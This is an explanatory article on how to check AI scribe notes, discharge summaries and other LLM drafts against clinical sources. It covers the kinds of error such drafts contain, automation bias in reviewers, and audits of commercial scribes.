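# Checking language-model summaries, extractions and case histories against clinical sources

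## What is being checked, and against which source

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on text, that writes by predicting likely continuations of its input. Doctors use LLMs to draft visit notes and summarise records, curators of genetic databases use them to extract findings from papers, and teachers use them to write patient cases. In each of these jobs, the output normally reports on earlier material, such as a conversation, a hospital file, a laboratory result or a publication, which is called the primary source. Verification means comparing the two before anyone relies on the output. How hard that is depends a good deal on what the source looks like and who has to consult it.

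### Four tasks and their sources

The best-known tool is the AI scribe, software that records a consultation and, soon after it ends, drafts a clinical note with a history, an examination and a plan. The recording is the primary source for checking the note. A transcript is easier to search, but the speech-recognition software that produced it may have got words wrong.

The clinician who saw the patient checks the draft and signs it. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the user of the scribe accountable for what enters the record and asks for a check every time, soon enough for the review to be meaningful. *AI safety scenario ambient scribe* (2025), from the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, also tells clinicians to review all output, and warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion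 and overlook evidence against it. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) is slightly less strict, saying doctors should check accuracy as far as is reasonably practicable. The clinician's check matters more in the UK because, according to the trade publication National Health Executive, the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, does not class a scribe as a medical device if it only transcribes, summarises, or drafts letters and suggests codes for a professional to review.

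When a man goes home after three weeks in hospital, an LLM might draft the hospital course summary, the part of the discharge summary that describes what happened during the admission. The primary source for checking it is the whole file: daily notes, drug charts, blood results and letters from other departments. The discharging doctor who signs the summary may have met the patient only in the last few days of his stay. She can't check the draft against her memory of events she didn't see, and reading the whole file would take up most of the time the draft saved.

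In genetics, the output is often a row in a table. Laboratories write variants, which are differences from a reference DNA sequence, in a standard notation called HGVS. Suppose a paper describes a child with c.1521_1523del in the gene *CFTR*, the most common cause of cystic fibrosis. The notation means that bases 1521 to 1523 of the coding sequence are missing. An LLM has to extract the gene, the variant and the patient who carries it. If it gets one digit wrong in each number and writes c.1531_1533del, the variant still looks well formed but refers to different bases. The primary source is the original paper, including its tables and supplementary files, or the laboratory report. The person responsible for the check is the curator who enters the row in a database or the clinical scientist who signs an interpretation based on it.

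The fourth task is writing a case history for teaching. A lecturer might paste in an anonymised record of appendicitis in pregnancy and ask for a 300-word case for third-year students. The record is then the primary source, as a published case report would be if she asked for a rewrite of one. If she asks for a case from a one-line prompt, the case isn't based on a real patient and can be checked only against her specification and the medical literature on the disease. The teacher or author does the checking, often with no formal sign-off. Janumpally, Nanua and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education*, advise users to validate the systems' claims, and relay a proposed rule for academic writing that people remain accountable for content an LLM created.

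### How an LLM produces text

An LLM handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens it has so far, including the source and the instructions, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, either the likeliest or a weighted random draw, adds it to the end and runs the calculation again. Write s for the source and instructions together, and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the draft. The probability of the whole draft is then

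P(y₁ … yₙ | s) = P(y₁ | s) × P(y₂ | s, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | s, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Every factor depends on the source s, which usually pulls the draft strongly towards its content. But no factor measures whether a finished sentence is faithful to s. The model produces a sentence because each token was likely enough given the source and the tokens before it. It can therefore report a normal chest X-ray that the source never mentions, because that finding is common in summaries about breathless patients.

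Summaries omit information because they are shorter than their sources. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) distinguishes extractive summaries, which select sentences from the source, from abstractive ones, which paraphrase them. LLM drafts are normally abstractive. Both kinds leave things out, but an extractive summary keeps the selected sentences intact, whereas rewording can change any fact.

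Additions and alterations have more to do with what the model learned in training. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that describes a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as answers. The right answer is Fermi, but special relativity and Einstein occur together so often in training text that a model may answer "Einstein" anyway, in effect ignoring the "not". In the paper's mathematical account, the odds of the wrong answer over the right one grow as the wrong association becomes more frequent in training relative to the right one.

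That derivation assumes that the prompt does little to shift the balance between the two candidates, which is nearly the problem it is meant to explain. The experiments are stronger evidence. Hu and colleagues gave eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists, and in one setting the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Many of the errors persisted even when the same model answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly, so a lack of knowledge can't fully explain them. On 500 everyday problems, where the prompt itself contained the decisive constraint, the models got between 3.6% and 36.4% wrong. None of the questions were clinical, and the researchers designed them to mislead the models, so these rates can't be used to estimate errors on visit notes. The same mechanism probably does affect clinical text,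 because it is full of strong associations and small negations.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a related problem in systems that retrieve documents and give them to a model. When the supplied text contradicts what the model learned in training, small changes in the order of the material or the layout of the prompt can change which one the model follows. A correct draft for one record is therefore limited evidence that the next draft will be correct.

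Telling the model to stick to the source helps, but does not prevent every error. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4, a 2023 model, to write notes from transcripts of mock consultations. One prompt ordered the model, partly in capitals, to add nothing that the transcript did not mention, and described every decision as life or death. Doctors still found nine unsupported or contradicted statements in the 25 notes written with that prompt, four of them serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. A later prompt reduced the serious errors to one. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, the company whose prompts they were improving.

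### Six errors in one short record

An invented record makes the possible errors easier to see. Bisoprolol and amlodipine are heart and blood-pressure drugs, and furosemide removes excess fluid. A pulmonary embolism is a clot in the lung, and an echocardiogram is an ultrasound scan of the heart.

1. Admitted 12 March 2026: woman, 67, breathless for three days, no chest pain.
2. Allergy: penicillin (rash).
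3. Takes bisoprolol 2.5 mg once daily. Stopped amlodipine in January (ankle swelling).
4. Brother had a pulmonary embolism at 50.
5. Impression: possible heart failure. Echocardiogram to follow.
6. Plan: start furosemide 40 mg once daily; repeat kidney function in one week.

Here is a flawed summary of it:

> A 67-year-old woman with a past pulmonary embolism came in on 12 March 2026 with three days of breathlessness and chest pain. She takes bisoprolol 2.5 mg once daily and amlodipine. Her chest X-ray was clear. The team diagnosed heart failure and started furosemide 40 mg once daily. An echocardiogram will follow, and she needs a repeat kidney function test in one week.

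| Error | Definition | Record | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | A statement that nothing in the source supports | No X-ray anywhere | Clear chest X-ray |
| Omission | A fact in the source that matters for the purpose and is missing from the output | Penicillin allergy (line 2) | Nothing |
| Distortion | A fact that is in the source but has changed in the output | No chest pain (line 1) | Chest pain |
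| Wrong attribution | Another person's history, presented as the patient's | Brother's embolism (line 4) | Her own embolism |
| Wrong time | A past state presented as current, or the reverse | Amlodipine, stopped in January (line 3) | A current drug |
| Wrong status | A suspicion or plan presented as settled or done | Possible heart failure (line 5) | Diagnosed heart failure |

Wrong attribution, wrong time and wrong status are all distortions, but they need separate names because a quick search misses them. A checker who searches the record for "pulmonary embolism", "amlodipine" or "heart failure" will find each term. The error is in whose embolism it was, when the patient took amlodipine or how sure the doctor was about the heart failure, so the checker has to read the line as well as find the word.

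Commercial products make errors much like the invented ones. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three AI scribes. They used an LLM to list suspected errors and discard the less important ones, then had two LLMs try to refute each of the rest. The surviving findings included notes of telephone consultations that contained a physical examination (fabrication) and a note with no allergy status, although the clinician had asked and the patient had answered (omission). An HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was about 7.7% in the transcript but 7.0% in the note (distortion). A maternal grandmother's cancer was attributed to the mother, and an ECG (heart tracing) that the patient still had to arrange with reception was recorded as performed that day. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026),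 includes an instruction for reviewing models that lists the same kinds of error, such as an uncle's history attributed to the father or a diagnosis assumed while the doctor was still considering it.

Timing errors are a particular risk in long records, where the same fact can appear many times with different values. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), rephrased notes described a current smoker as a former smoker, and a pulse of 95 as the "most recent" reading when it wasn't. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) tests software that builds patient timelines from record narratives. Human reviewers found at least one timing error in 50 of 52 notes, though they used a strict standard that also penalised dates for being too imprecise.

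Researchers classify these errors differently, which affects how to read their figures. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) uses four classes: omission, addition, wrong output, and irrelevant or misplaced text. Asgari and colleagues put everything except omission under hallucination, the common name for unsupported output, and split it into fabrication, negation, unsupported claims about causes, and the mixing of unrelated topics. The lost "no" before "chest pain" would count as a hallucination for Asgari and colleagues and presumably as a wrong output for Biro and colleagues. Whether a missing detail counts as an omission also depends on what the summary is for. The brother's embolism might matter to a doctor looking for the cause of her breathlessness and hardly at all to the physiotherapist who sees her next month, but summaries for both should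 include the penicillin allergy.

### Verification is not a plausibility check

An experienced doctor who read the flawed summary without the record would probably find little wrong with it. Women of 67 do get heart failure, people with heart failure do take these drugs, and X-rays are often clear. If anything, the details fit together too well: chest pain, breathlessness and a past embolism suggest a new clot, so she might order a scan for one, and if she also suspected a chest infection, she would have no reason to avoid penicillin. She has judged the summary's plausibility, which is whether its statements could be true of a patient like this. To verify the summary, she would need to check whether this patient's record supports those statements.

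Two findings from Fox and colleagues show how different those questions are. In one note, a temperature that the patient had taken at home appeared among the vital signs as 13.7°C. Any clinician would catch that error without the transcript. In another, the doctor had prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note recorded 500 mg up to four times daily. That is half the maximum dose prescribed but still an ordinary regimen, so a clinician could catch the error only by checking the transcript. *CuraView* (2026) builds the same distinction into its error classes by judging each sentence against the patient's own record instead of general medical knowledge. In its example of a negation error, "no history of diabetes" becomes "history of diabetes", and a checker can't tell from medical knowledge which is right for a given person.

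Verification also has to run in two directions. To find additions and alterations, the checker looks in the source for support for each statement in the output. To find omissions, she starts from the source and checks whether each relevant fact appears in the output. A clinician who reads only the draft can do neither check. Asgari and colleagues had their doctors do both, which meant checking 12,999 sentences in the notes and 49,590 in the transcripts.

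The source itself can be wrong. NHS England points out that a recording may accurately capture a clinician attributing the wrong diagnosis to a patient, and that a transcript may not match its recording. A note can agree with such a source line by line and still mislead. Records carry old mistakes from one admission to the next, and papers contain misprinted variants. Verification establishes that an output is faithful to its source, but finding out whether the source is true may take a call to the patient or the laboratory.

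Sources are incomplete too. *AI scribe tools are missing essential non-verbal cues* (Medical Protection, 2026) responds to a University of Edinburgh review of what scribes fail to capture, including gestures and facial expressions. An audio recording misses a wince during an examination unless someone mentions it. Such gaps can lead a model to fabricate details. In a chest pain consultation that Fox and colleagues used, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. This error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. The note should have said "unknown", with a prompt to ask again.

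The recording and transcript behind a visit note may also be available only for a limited time. NHS England allows an organisation to delete them once a professional has signed the summary as accurate, unless it needs them to monitor the tool. Once they are deleted, anyone who doubts the note can check it only against what the doctor and patient remember.

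## Why errors in a fluent draft are easy to miss

A doctor can check the note against the recording while the recording still exists. It is quicker to read the note through, change whatever looks wrong and sign, but this catches fewer errors than it seems to, partly because most errors can't be detected from the draft alone, and partly because people are bad at finding faults in a product that is usually right. Psychologists studied the second problem in flight simulators and image searches before LLMs existed, so some of what follows is inferred from other kinds of automation.

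### Two searches with different costs

To find fabrications and distortions, a checker compares each statement in the draft with the source. A draft with 40 statements takes 40 comparisons, so the work grows with the length of the draft. To find omissions, the checker has to look for every fact from the source in the draft, so the work grows with the length of the source, however short the draft is.

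The file of a man who spent three weeks in hospital might hold several thousand facts, and the summary 40 statements. Asking the LLM for a shorter summary makes checking for fabrications faster, but checking for omissions takes as long as before, and there are more of them to find. Even for visit notes, the transcripts that Asgari and colleagues used had almost four times as many sentences as the notes.

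Rereading the draft alone can't confirm that it matches the patient's record, however careful the reader is. Suppose two patients have identical summaries that say "She has no known allergies." One patient's record agrees, but the other's lists a penicillin allergy. A reader relying only on the summaries and her medical knowledge has to reach the same conclusion about both patients, so she will be wrong about one of them. Rereading does catch text that conflicts with medical knowledge or contradicts itself, and it can reveal an empty allergy heading, but not what belongs under it.

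A doctor who rereads the note of her own consultation can check it against her memory, but omissions are harder to catch this way than other errors. As Biro and colleagues point out, she can spot an addition or a wrong statement by recognising that the text is off, but to spot an omission she has to recall the missing detail unprompted. In their simulated consultations, 88 of the 127 errors were omissions. They didn't measure how often a doctor relying on memory would miss each kind, so the claim that omissions are harder to catch is an argument from psychology, not a result.

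### Automation bias

Research on automation bias began in aviation. Skitka's *Automation* reports an experiment for NASA in which 80 students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button when certain events occurred. Half of them had an automated aid that announced the events and recommended a response. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

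The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students who relied on the gauges throughout. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of those six instructions on average. They made these errors even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

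In draft notes, missing an unannounced event resembles missing an omission, because a doctor who would have gone through the visit fact by fact to write the note may now attend only to the facts the draft presents. Following a wrong instruction resembles accepting a fabrication or distortion that she could have checked against the source. The analogy is loose, since the students had only seconds to react and no patient to worry about. Students with the aid also did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, so automation can reduce the total number of errors and still make people worse at catching the ones it causes.

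In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed studies from health care and elsewhere and found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automation, even in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis, when the automated answer was hard to verify. The bias had usually been attributed to having too many things to do at once. Checking a discharge summary against three weeks of notes fits their description of a single, hard-to-verify task well. However, they found the literature fragmented, and in an experiment with prescribing software, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, neither task complexity nor interruptions affected the errors. The bias still appeared in that experiment, as it did when radiologists saw wrong suggestions about mammograms.

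The ECG printout is an older and closer parallel to a draft note. It shows the machine's interpretation on the same sheet as the heart tracing. *Black Box Warning*, a commentary on LLMs in infectious disease, cites a study of ECGs that the machine had mislabelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases. They did so with the source on the same sheet, so linking a draft note to its transcript is unlikely to solve the problem.

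There is also direct evidence for LLMs, though it concerns diagnostic advice, not notes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which physicians who could consult LLM suggestions with planted errors reasoned less accurately than those whose suggestions had none, even though all of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI. It also cites an experiment in which wrong advice did about as much harm when physicians thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI. A consultant who countersigns a trainee's note may therefore face a similar problem.

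Holding the clinician who signs a draft accountable for it is a common remedy, but the evidence is mixed. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, list training and an emphasis on accountability among the factors that reduce automation bias. Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a commentary on AI scribes, conclude from research across industries that neither seems to be a viable strategy. An experiment with airline-style cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, also titled *Automation bias*, may explain some of the disagreement. Imposing accountability on pilots made no significant difference to their performance, but pilots who *felt* accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. The researchers found that pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first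 place. A policy that makes the clinician responsible is therefore probably less effective than intended.

### Errors are rare per sentence and common per note

Asgari and colleagues classed 1.47% of the sentences in their notes as unsupported or contradicted. Suppose every sentence in a 30-sentence note has that chance of being wrong, and that an error in one sentence makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that the note contains no such error is then

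(1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 0.64

so about 36% of notes contain at least one. For notes of 10 sentences the figure is 14%, and for notes of 60 sentences it is 59%. Independence is the weak assumption. A misheard drug name may reappear in the history, the medication list and the plan, and a noisy recording may spoil several sentences at once. The average stays at 0.44 errors per note whatever the pattern, but if the faulty notes had three errors each, only about 15% of notes would be faulty. The calculation also leaves out omissions, which have no sentence to be counted in.

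People are bad at finding rare things. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search artificial images for a target. According to the summary in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. The drop was steeper among players of a baggage-screening game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that they spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

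Signal detection theory, the standard model of search tasks like these, separates two reasons a searcher might miss a target. She may be poor at telling targets from harmless items, or she may need a lot of evidence before she reports one. The first depends on her sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), and the second on her criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. H is the share of targets she reports, F is the share of harmless items she reports by mistake, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. With d′ = 2 and c = 0, she misses 16% of targets. If c rises to 1 with the same sensitivity, she misses 50%, and her false alarms fall from 16% to 2%.

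The rarity of a target affects the criterion, which is how much evidence people need before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people shifted strongly towards answering "absent" when targets were rare, with no reliable change in sensitivity, their ability to tell whether a target was there. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average may be too high. The result still suggests that a reviewer who passes a faulty sentence may be able to recognise the fault, but needs stronger evidence to flag it after reading dozens of sound sentences.

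All of this research used images, so applying it to LLM drafts is an inference. Two things could weaken it. The effect was larger when experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right, and doctors who sign notes seldom get such feedback. It's also unclear whether to count each sentence or each whole note as an item. For a reviewer who judges sentence by sentence, errors are about as rare as targets were in Wolfe and colleagues' hardest condition. If she judges whole notes, and the 36% estimate is roughly right, errors aren't rare. But the errors she most needs to find, those that could change treatment, are rarer than errors in general.

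Telling reviewers to slow down may not help much. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to improve the detection of rare targets, including forcing slower responses and having two people search together. The only one that worked was interspersing short bursts in which targets were common and searchers received feedback, but it also produced more false alarms. A hospital could try the equivalent by planting known errors in practice drafts, though reviewers would also make some needless corrections.

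### Fluent wording, haste and memory

In a note written by a person, a gap or an awkward phrase may show where the writer was unsure. In an LLM draft, unsupported sentences usually read as smoothly as supported ones, so the reader can't tell from the prose which sentences to check. Readers may still trust good prose because of their years of reading human notes. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias worse, but a search of four databases in July and August 2026 found no study that tested this directly.

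Fluency may matter more as models improve. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* describes newer systems as making fewer obvious errors but more that readers don't recognise. Its evidence is a small experiment with ChatGPT that, by the paper's own account, can't support definite conclusions. Even if subtle errors don't become more numerous, they probably make up a larger share of the total as obvious ones disappear.

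Time pressure has somewhat better support. Goddard and colleagues list workload and time constraints among the conditions that influence automation bias. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has usually been reliable, they are juggling several tasks and their shift is ending. Most of that evidence comes from older decision aids, and the prescribing experiment found no effect of interruptions, which counts against a simple version of the claim. Drawing on human-factors research, Preston and colleagues argue that an organisation that buys an AI scribe to save time expects quick checking, so a doctor who checks slowly seems to defeat the scribe's purpose. They did not time any reviewers.

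Memory also fades. A doctor can't check a note until the scribe has produced it, so she reviews it after the patient has left, perhaps at the end of a clinic in which she saw four people with back pain. Preston and colleagues expect her to find it hard to keep similar consultations apart. Worse, reading the draft may change what she remembers. When pilots in the cockpit study explained their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A doctor who reads "denies chest pain" at six in the evening might likewise come to remember asking the question, and the draft would then have altered the only source she is checking it against. This is a hypothesis, since nobody in the cockpit study was reviewing a note, but it's a good reason to check soon after the visit and keep the transcript at hand.

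### How many faulty notes remain

Suppose that 313 of 1,000 notes contain a failure, close to the proportion in the title of Fox and colleagues' *One note in three*. If reviewers correct 30% of the faulty notes, about 219 remain (313 × 0.70), whereas if they correct 90%, about 31 remain (313 × 0.10). The software is the same in both cases, so the difference of 188 notes is due entirely to the reviewers.

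The calculation assumes that reviewers never introduce errors of their own and that a corrected note is completely correct. The second assumption is optimistic, because Biro and colleagues found 127 errors in their 31 faulty notes, or about four per note. If a reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each of four errors independently, she catches all four in only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of notes, and about 108 of the 313 faulty notes still contain at least one error. A "90% detection rate" can therefore leave 31 or 108 faulty notes, depending on whether the rate is per note or per error.

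The errors that remain after review also tend to be the plausible ones. Reviewers will remove the temperature of 13.7°C and leave the halved paracetamol dose, so the signed note gives the next reader less reason to suspect an error than the draft would have.

A more accurate model can still be an improvement even if it makes reviewers complacent. If a new model reduced the faulty notes from 313 to 31, and reviewers corrected only 30% of them instead of 60%, about 22 would remain, compared with 125 before. Even if reviewers corrected none, only 31 would remain.

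### When a draft saves time

A draft saves time only if

time to check + time to correct < time to write

Comparing the time it takes to write a note with the time it takes to check a drafted one is fair only if the two notes end up equally good. Suppose, using invented figures, that a doctor needs six minutes to write the note for a 15-minute consultation. Reading the full transcript for omissions at twice the speed of speech would take seven and a half minutes, which is longer than writing the note. Looking up support for each of the draft's 30 sentences, at eight seconds each, would take four minutes. That leaves two minutes for corrections before the draft stops saving time, and she would have to rely on memory to notice anything missing. Just rereading the draft takes about one minute and saves nearly five, so most of the apparent saving in this example comes from not verifying.

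Hospital course summaries work differently, because their author has to read the file in any case. The time to write is reading plus composing, and a proper check for omissions involves the same reading. What the draft can save is the composing, minus the time it takes to match statements to passages and make corrections. If a hospital reports a larger saving than that, someone has probably stopped reading the file. (Doctors who write summaries by hand don't always read all of it either, which is why a study needs to compare the finished summaries as well as the minutes.)

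Preston and colleagues acknowledge early studies suggesting that clinicians with AI scribes spend less time on notes, but argue that these measurements can miss work that moves elsewhere. If a scribe records "we might refer you" as a referral, a secretary or another doctor has to sort it out later without having heard the conversation.

Drafts may have benefits besides saving time. A draft may be more complete than what a tired doctor would have typed, and may make writing the note less tiring. A junior doctor interviewed after simulated ward rounds for *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* thought the scribe captured detail that would be hard to write down even at the bedside. *For the record*, a review of voice tools, reports that AI-generated notes score well for organisation and thoroughness, but warns that they can contain omissions and fabrications serious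 enough to change a patient's management. Greater detail also means more statements to check, and another doctor in the ward-round study said that someone would still have to review everything.

Using the scribe to prompt the doctor may be a safer way to make notes more complete. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, participants valued reminders about assessments they had missed, such as a risk assessment, although some worried that the summaries would steer their thinking. A doctor who follows a mistaken reminder asks one unnecessary question, but an error in the note can stay in the record for years.

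Evidence on mental effort is mixed. Preston and colleagues report that clinicians interviewed about AI scribes described a lighter workload, but students in Skitka's study found the task just as difficult with the aid as without it. Writing the note can also help a doctor work out what is wrong with the patient, so a doctor who doesn't write it may lose some of that thinking. The loss hardly matters in a routine blood-pressure review, but when a patient's symptoms don't yet fit together, the doctor might do better to write the assessment herself and let the scribe draft the rest.

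## Audits of notes and summaries against recordings and records

The harm from hasty checking depends on how many errors the drafts contain. Auditors estimate the number of errors by comparing unedited drafts with the source recordings or records. For AI scribes, their main figures range from errors in 1.47% of sentences to errors in 70% of notes. Some of this variation comes from the software, but much comes from how auditors define and count errors.

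### Three commercial scribes on the same consultations

In their August 2026 audit, Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, labelled A, B and C. In 57 of them, British clinicians talked to actors playing patients. Another 45 were simulated American outpatient visits, and the researchers wrote the remaining 40. Scribes B and C received replayed audio. Scribe A received the transcript and produced two notes per consultation, in different formats. The three products generated 565 notes, most of them that month.

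AI models both found and verified the errors. Claude Opus 5 read every note 12 times, looking for a particular kind of error in each of 11 passes and for anything else in the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each received the full note and transcript for each of these 5,898 candidates, with instructions to refute the candidate if they could. A candidate counted as verified if both models upheld it, or if they disagreed and GPT-5.4 upheld it. This left 618 verified candidates. Claude refuted more candidates than GPT-5.5 did (90.6% against 81.3%), even though Claude had proposed them.

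The 618 findings came from 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The researchers calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling whole consultations at random, because notes on the same consultation share a transcript and aren't independent. The interval therefore accounts for chance in which consultations were audited, but not for differences in how errors are judged, which turned out to matter far more.

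Some of the 618 findings are repeats, since two passes could report the same error. When the researchers grouped findings that a single correction would resolve, they counted about 265 distinct errors, or 1.5 per faulty note. Grouping by similar wording gives two to three per faulty note. In the older study by Biro and colleagues, faulty notes had about four errors each. If the true number is closer to 1.5, a reviewer who finds one error is more likely to have found them all.

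The largest group, with 111 findings, concerned allergies and medicines. One note replaced ibuprofen, which the patient took for period pain, with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Another changed Cetraben, a moisturiser, into cetirizine, an antihistamine. Another 93 findings were invented names or sexes. A patient who gave his name as John Smith became "a 32-year-old woman", and one whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. In 53 findings, all from Scribe A, the note left out a working diagnosis that the doctor had told the patient.

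The notes that described physical examinations during telephone consultations came from Scribes B and C. In one of these consultations, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. The note still had an examination section describing the rash, which the next doctor would assume a colleague had seen. There were 42 findings of this kind, or about 13 distinct errors, from ten consultations. The researchers could not calculate a rate because they had no reliable record of which other consultations took place by telephone.

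One error didn't belong to any of the researchers' categories. A clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately changed their mind and chose a wrist brace, but notes from two products recorded that the splint had been fitted.

The 31.3% may be too high for a hospital whose scribe can read the patient's record. None of the three products had a record to consult, and excluding invented identities and dates lowers the figure to 24.8%. In other respects the figure is probably too low, because it omits any error that all 12 passes missed and nobody checked the 7,780 candidates that Claude had set aside as unimportant. It also depends on the mix of consultations, since 43.4% of notes on the British recordings had a verified error, compared with 28.3% on the American visits and less than 20% on the cases the researchers wrote.

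The researchers work at Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI. None of its commercial products were involved in the audit, but the company stands to gain if hospitals conclude that they need more evaluation. The team released its prompts, its verdicts and all 618 findings, so others can repeat the method or challenge individual judgements. It withheld the notes because of the scribe companies' terms of service.

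### What happened when the instruction changed

The reviewing models were instructed to refute a candidate error if refuting it was at all defensible or if they were uncertain. Paraphrases, reasonable clinical inferences, normal documentation habits and clinically unimportant differences didn't count as errors.

To measure the effect of this instruction, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 repeat its review of 115 of the notes (1,295 candidates) under a lenient one. The model now had to decide whether a reasonable reviewer would want the error corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable. The model, its settings, the notes and the transcripts did not change.

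| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with a verified error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with GPT-5.4 settling disagreements, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

With the new instruction, Claude verified 1,023 candidates instead of 121. All 902 changed verdicts went from refuted to verified. Under the same strict wording, GPT-5.5 alone flagged about twice as many notes as Claude. Adding GPT-5.5 and the tiebreak to Claude hardly changed the count.

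When the candidate error was text under the wrong heading, the strict panel verified 4.3% of cases, while the reviewer given the lenient instruction verified 88.5%. For example, if a note mentioned a penicillin allergy only in the paragraph on family history, a strict reviewer could reject the error because the fact is in the note, while a lenient one could accept it because nobody writing a prescription would look there.

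There is no independent standard for what counts as an error, so neither 27.8% nor 96.5% is the true error rate. The lenient figure, 96.5%, is more useful to a practice manager who wants to know how much editing the doctors will face, since it suggests that nearly every draft needs some correction. The strict figure, 27.8%, is closer to the share of notes with an error that nobody could reasonably defend.

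The strict instruction also changed which kinds of error the panel verified. Across the whole audit, it verified 32.2% of suspected wrong doses and measurements and 24.6% of suspected fabrications, but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. A reviewer can confirm a wrong dose by comparing two numbers, but confirming an omission also requires deciding that the fact belonged in the note. Under this instruction, any doubt about that was enough to refute the suspected omission. GPT-5.5 reviewed 40 refuted omissions and classed ten as refuted because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

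This largely explains why omissions made up only 23.1% of the verified findings. If the panel had verified suspected omissions at the same rate as suspected fabrications, it would have accepted about 315 of the 1,284 candidates from the omission search instead of 78, and omissions would have made up about 44% of all findings.

### What two clinicians made of the findings

Two clinicians judged samples of the candidates without knowing which ones the panel had verified. Fox, a physician, accepted 20 of 21 verified findings as genuine errors. A clinician who had no other role in the study accepted all 12 from a separate sample. Most of the 618 are therefore probably real, although with samples this small the true share could be as low as about 76%.

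The samples also included 13 candidates that the panel had rated as important but refuted. The clinicians accepted all 13 as genuine and graded 11 of them critical, meaning they could plausibly change a patient's care or safety. The panel had refuted 1,697 such candidates in total. If the 13 are at all typical, the strict count leaves out many errors that a doctor would want to know about.

Another explanation is that the clinicians accepted almost anything. Together they rejected one of the 46 items. Fox and colleagues didn't include any deliberately false allegations of error, so they can't tell whether a clinician would have noticed one. Someone who receives a computer's list of alleged errors, complete with quotations, may well be inclined to agree with it, which would be automation bias in the auditors.

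The clinicians' views on severity were less consistent. The models had graded 476 of 617 findings as critical. Fox moved four of the 20 accepted findings up a grade, whereas the independent clinician moved three of 12 down. The proportion graded critical can't be generalized to all scribe errors, because the importance filter and the panel had already removed many trivial ones.

### Scripted visits and sentence counts

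Biro and colleagues tested two commercial AI scribes using scripts made from recordings of 11 real outpatient visits. A researcher read the patient's lines and a medical resident read the doctor's with the scribe running, and the residents then checked the draft notes for errors. Two residents read each script for each product, which produced 44 notes. The residents found errors in 31 (70%). The study was published in January 2025, so the software dates from 2024 or earlier.

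The two products made almost the same number of errors, 66 and 61, but of different kinds. Omissions made up 83% of the first product's errors and 54% of the second's. One of the first product's notes, for example, described an ear examination without specifying which ear. Irrelevant or misplaced text made up 6% of the first product's errors and 25% of the second's. Because both products were tested on the same scripts and reviewed by the same method, the difference in the kinds of error probably comes from the software.

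Scribes may have improved, but comparing the 70% in this study with the 31.3% in the 2026 audit does not show it, because the residents used their own judgement of what was wrong with a note and nobody had told them to excuse whatever they could. Under the lenient instruction, the 2026 products did worse than 70%.

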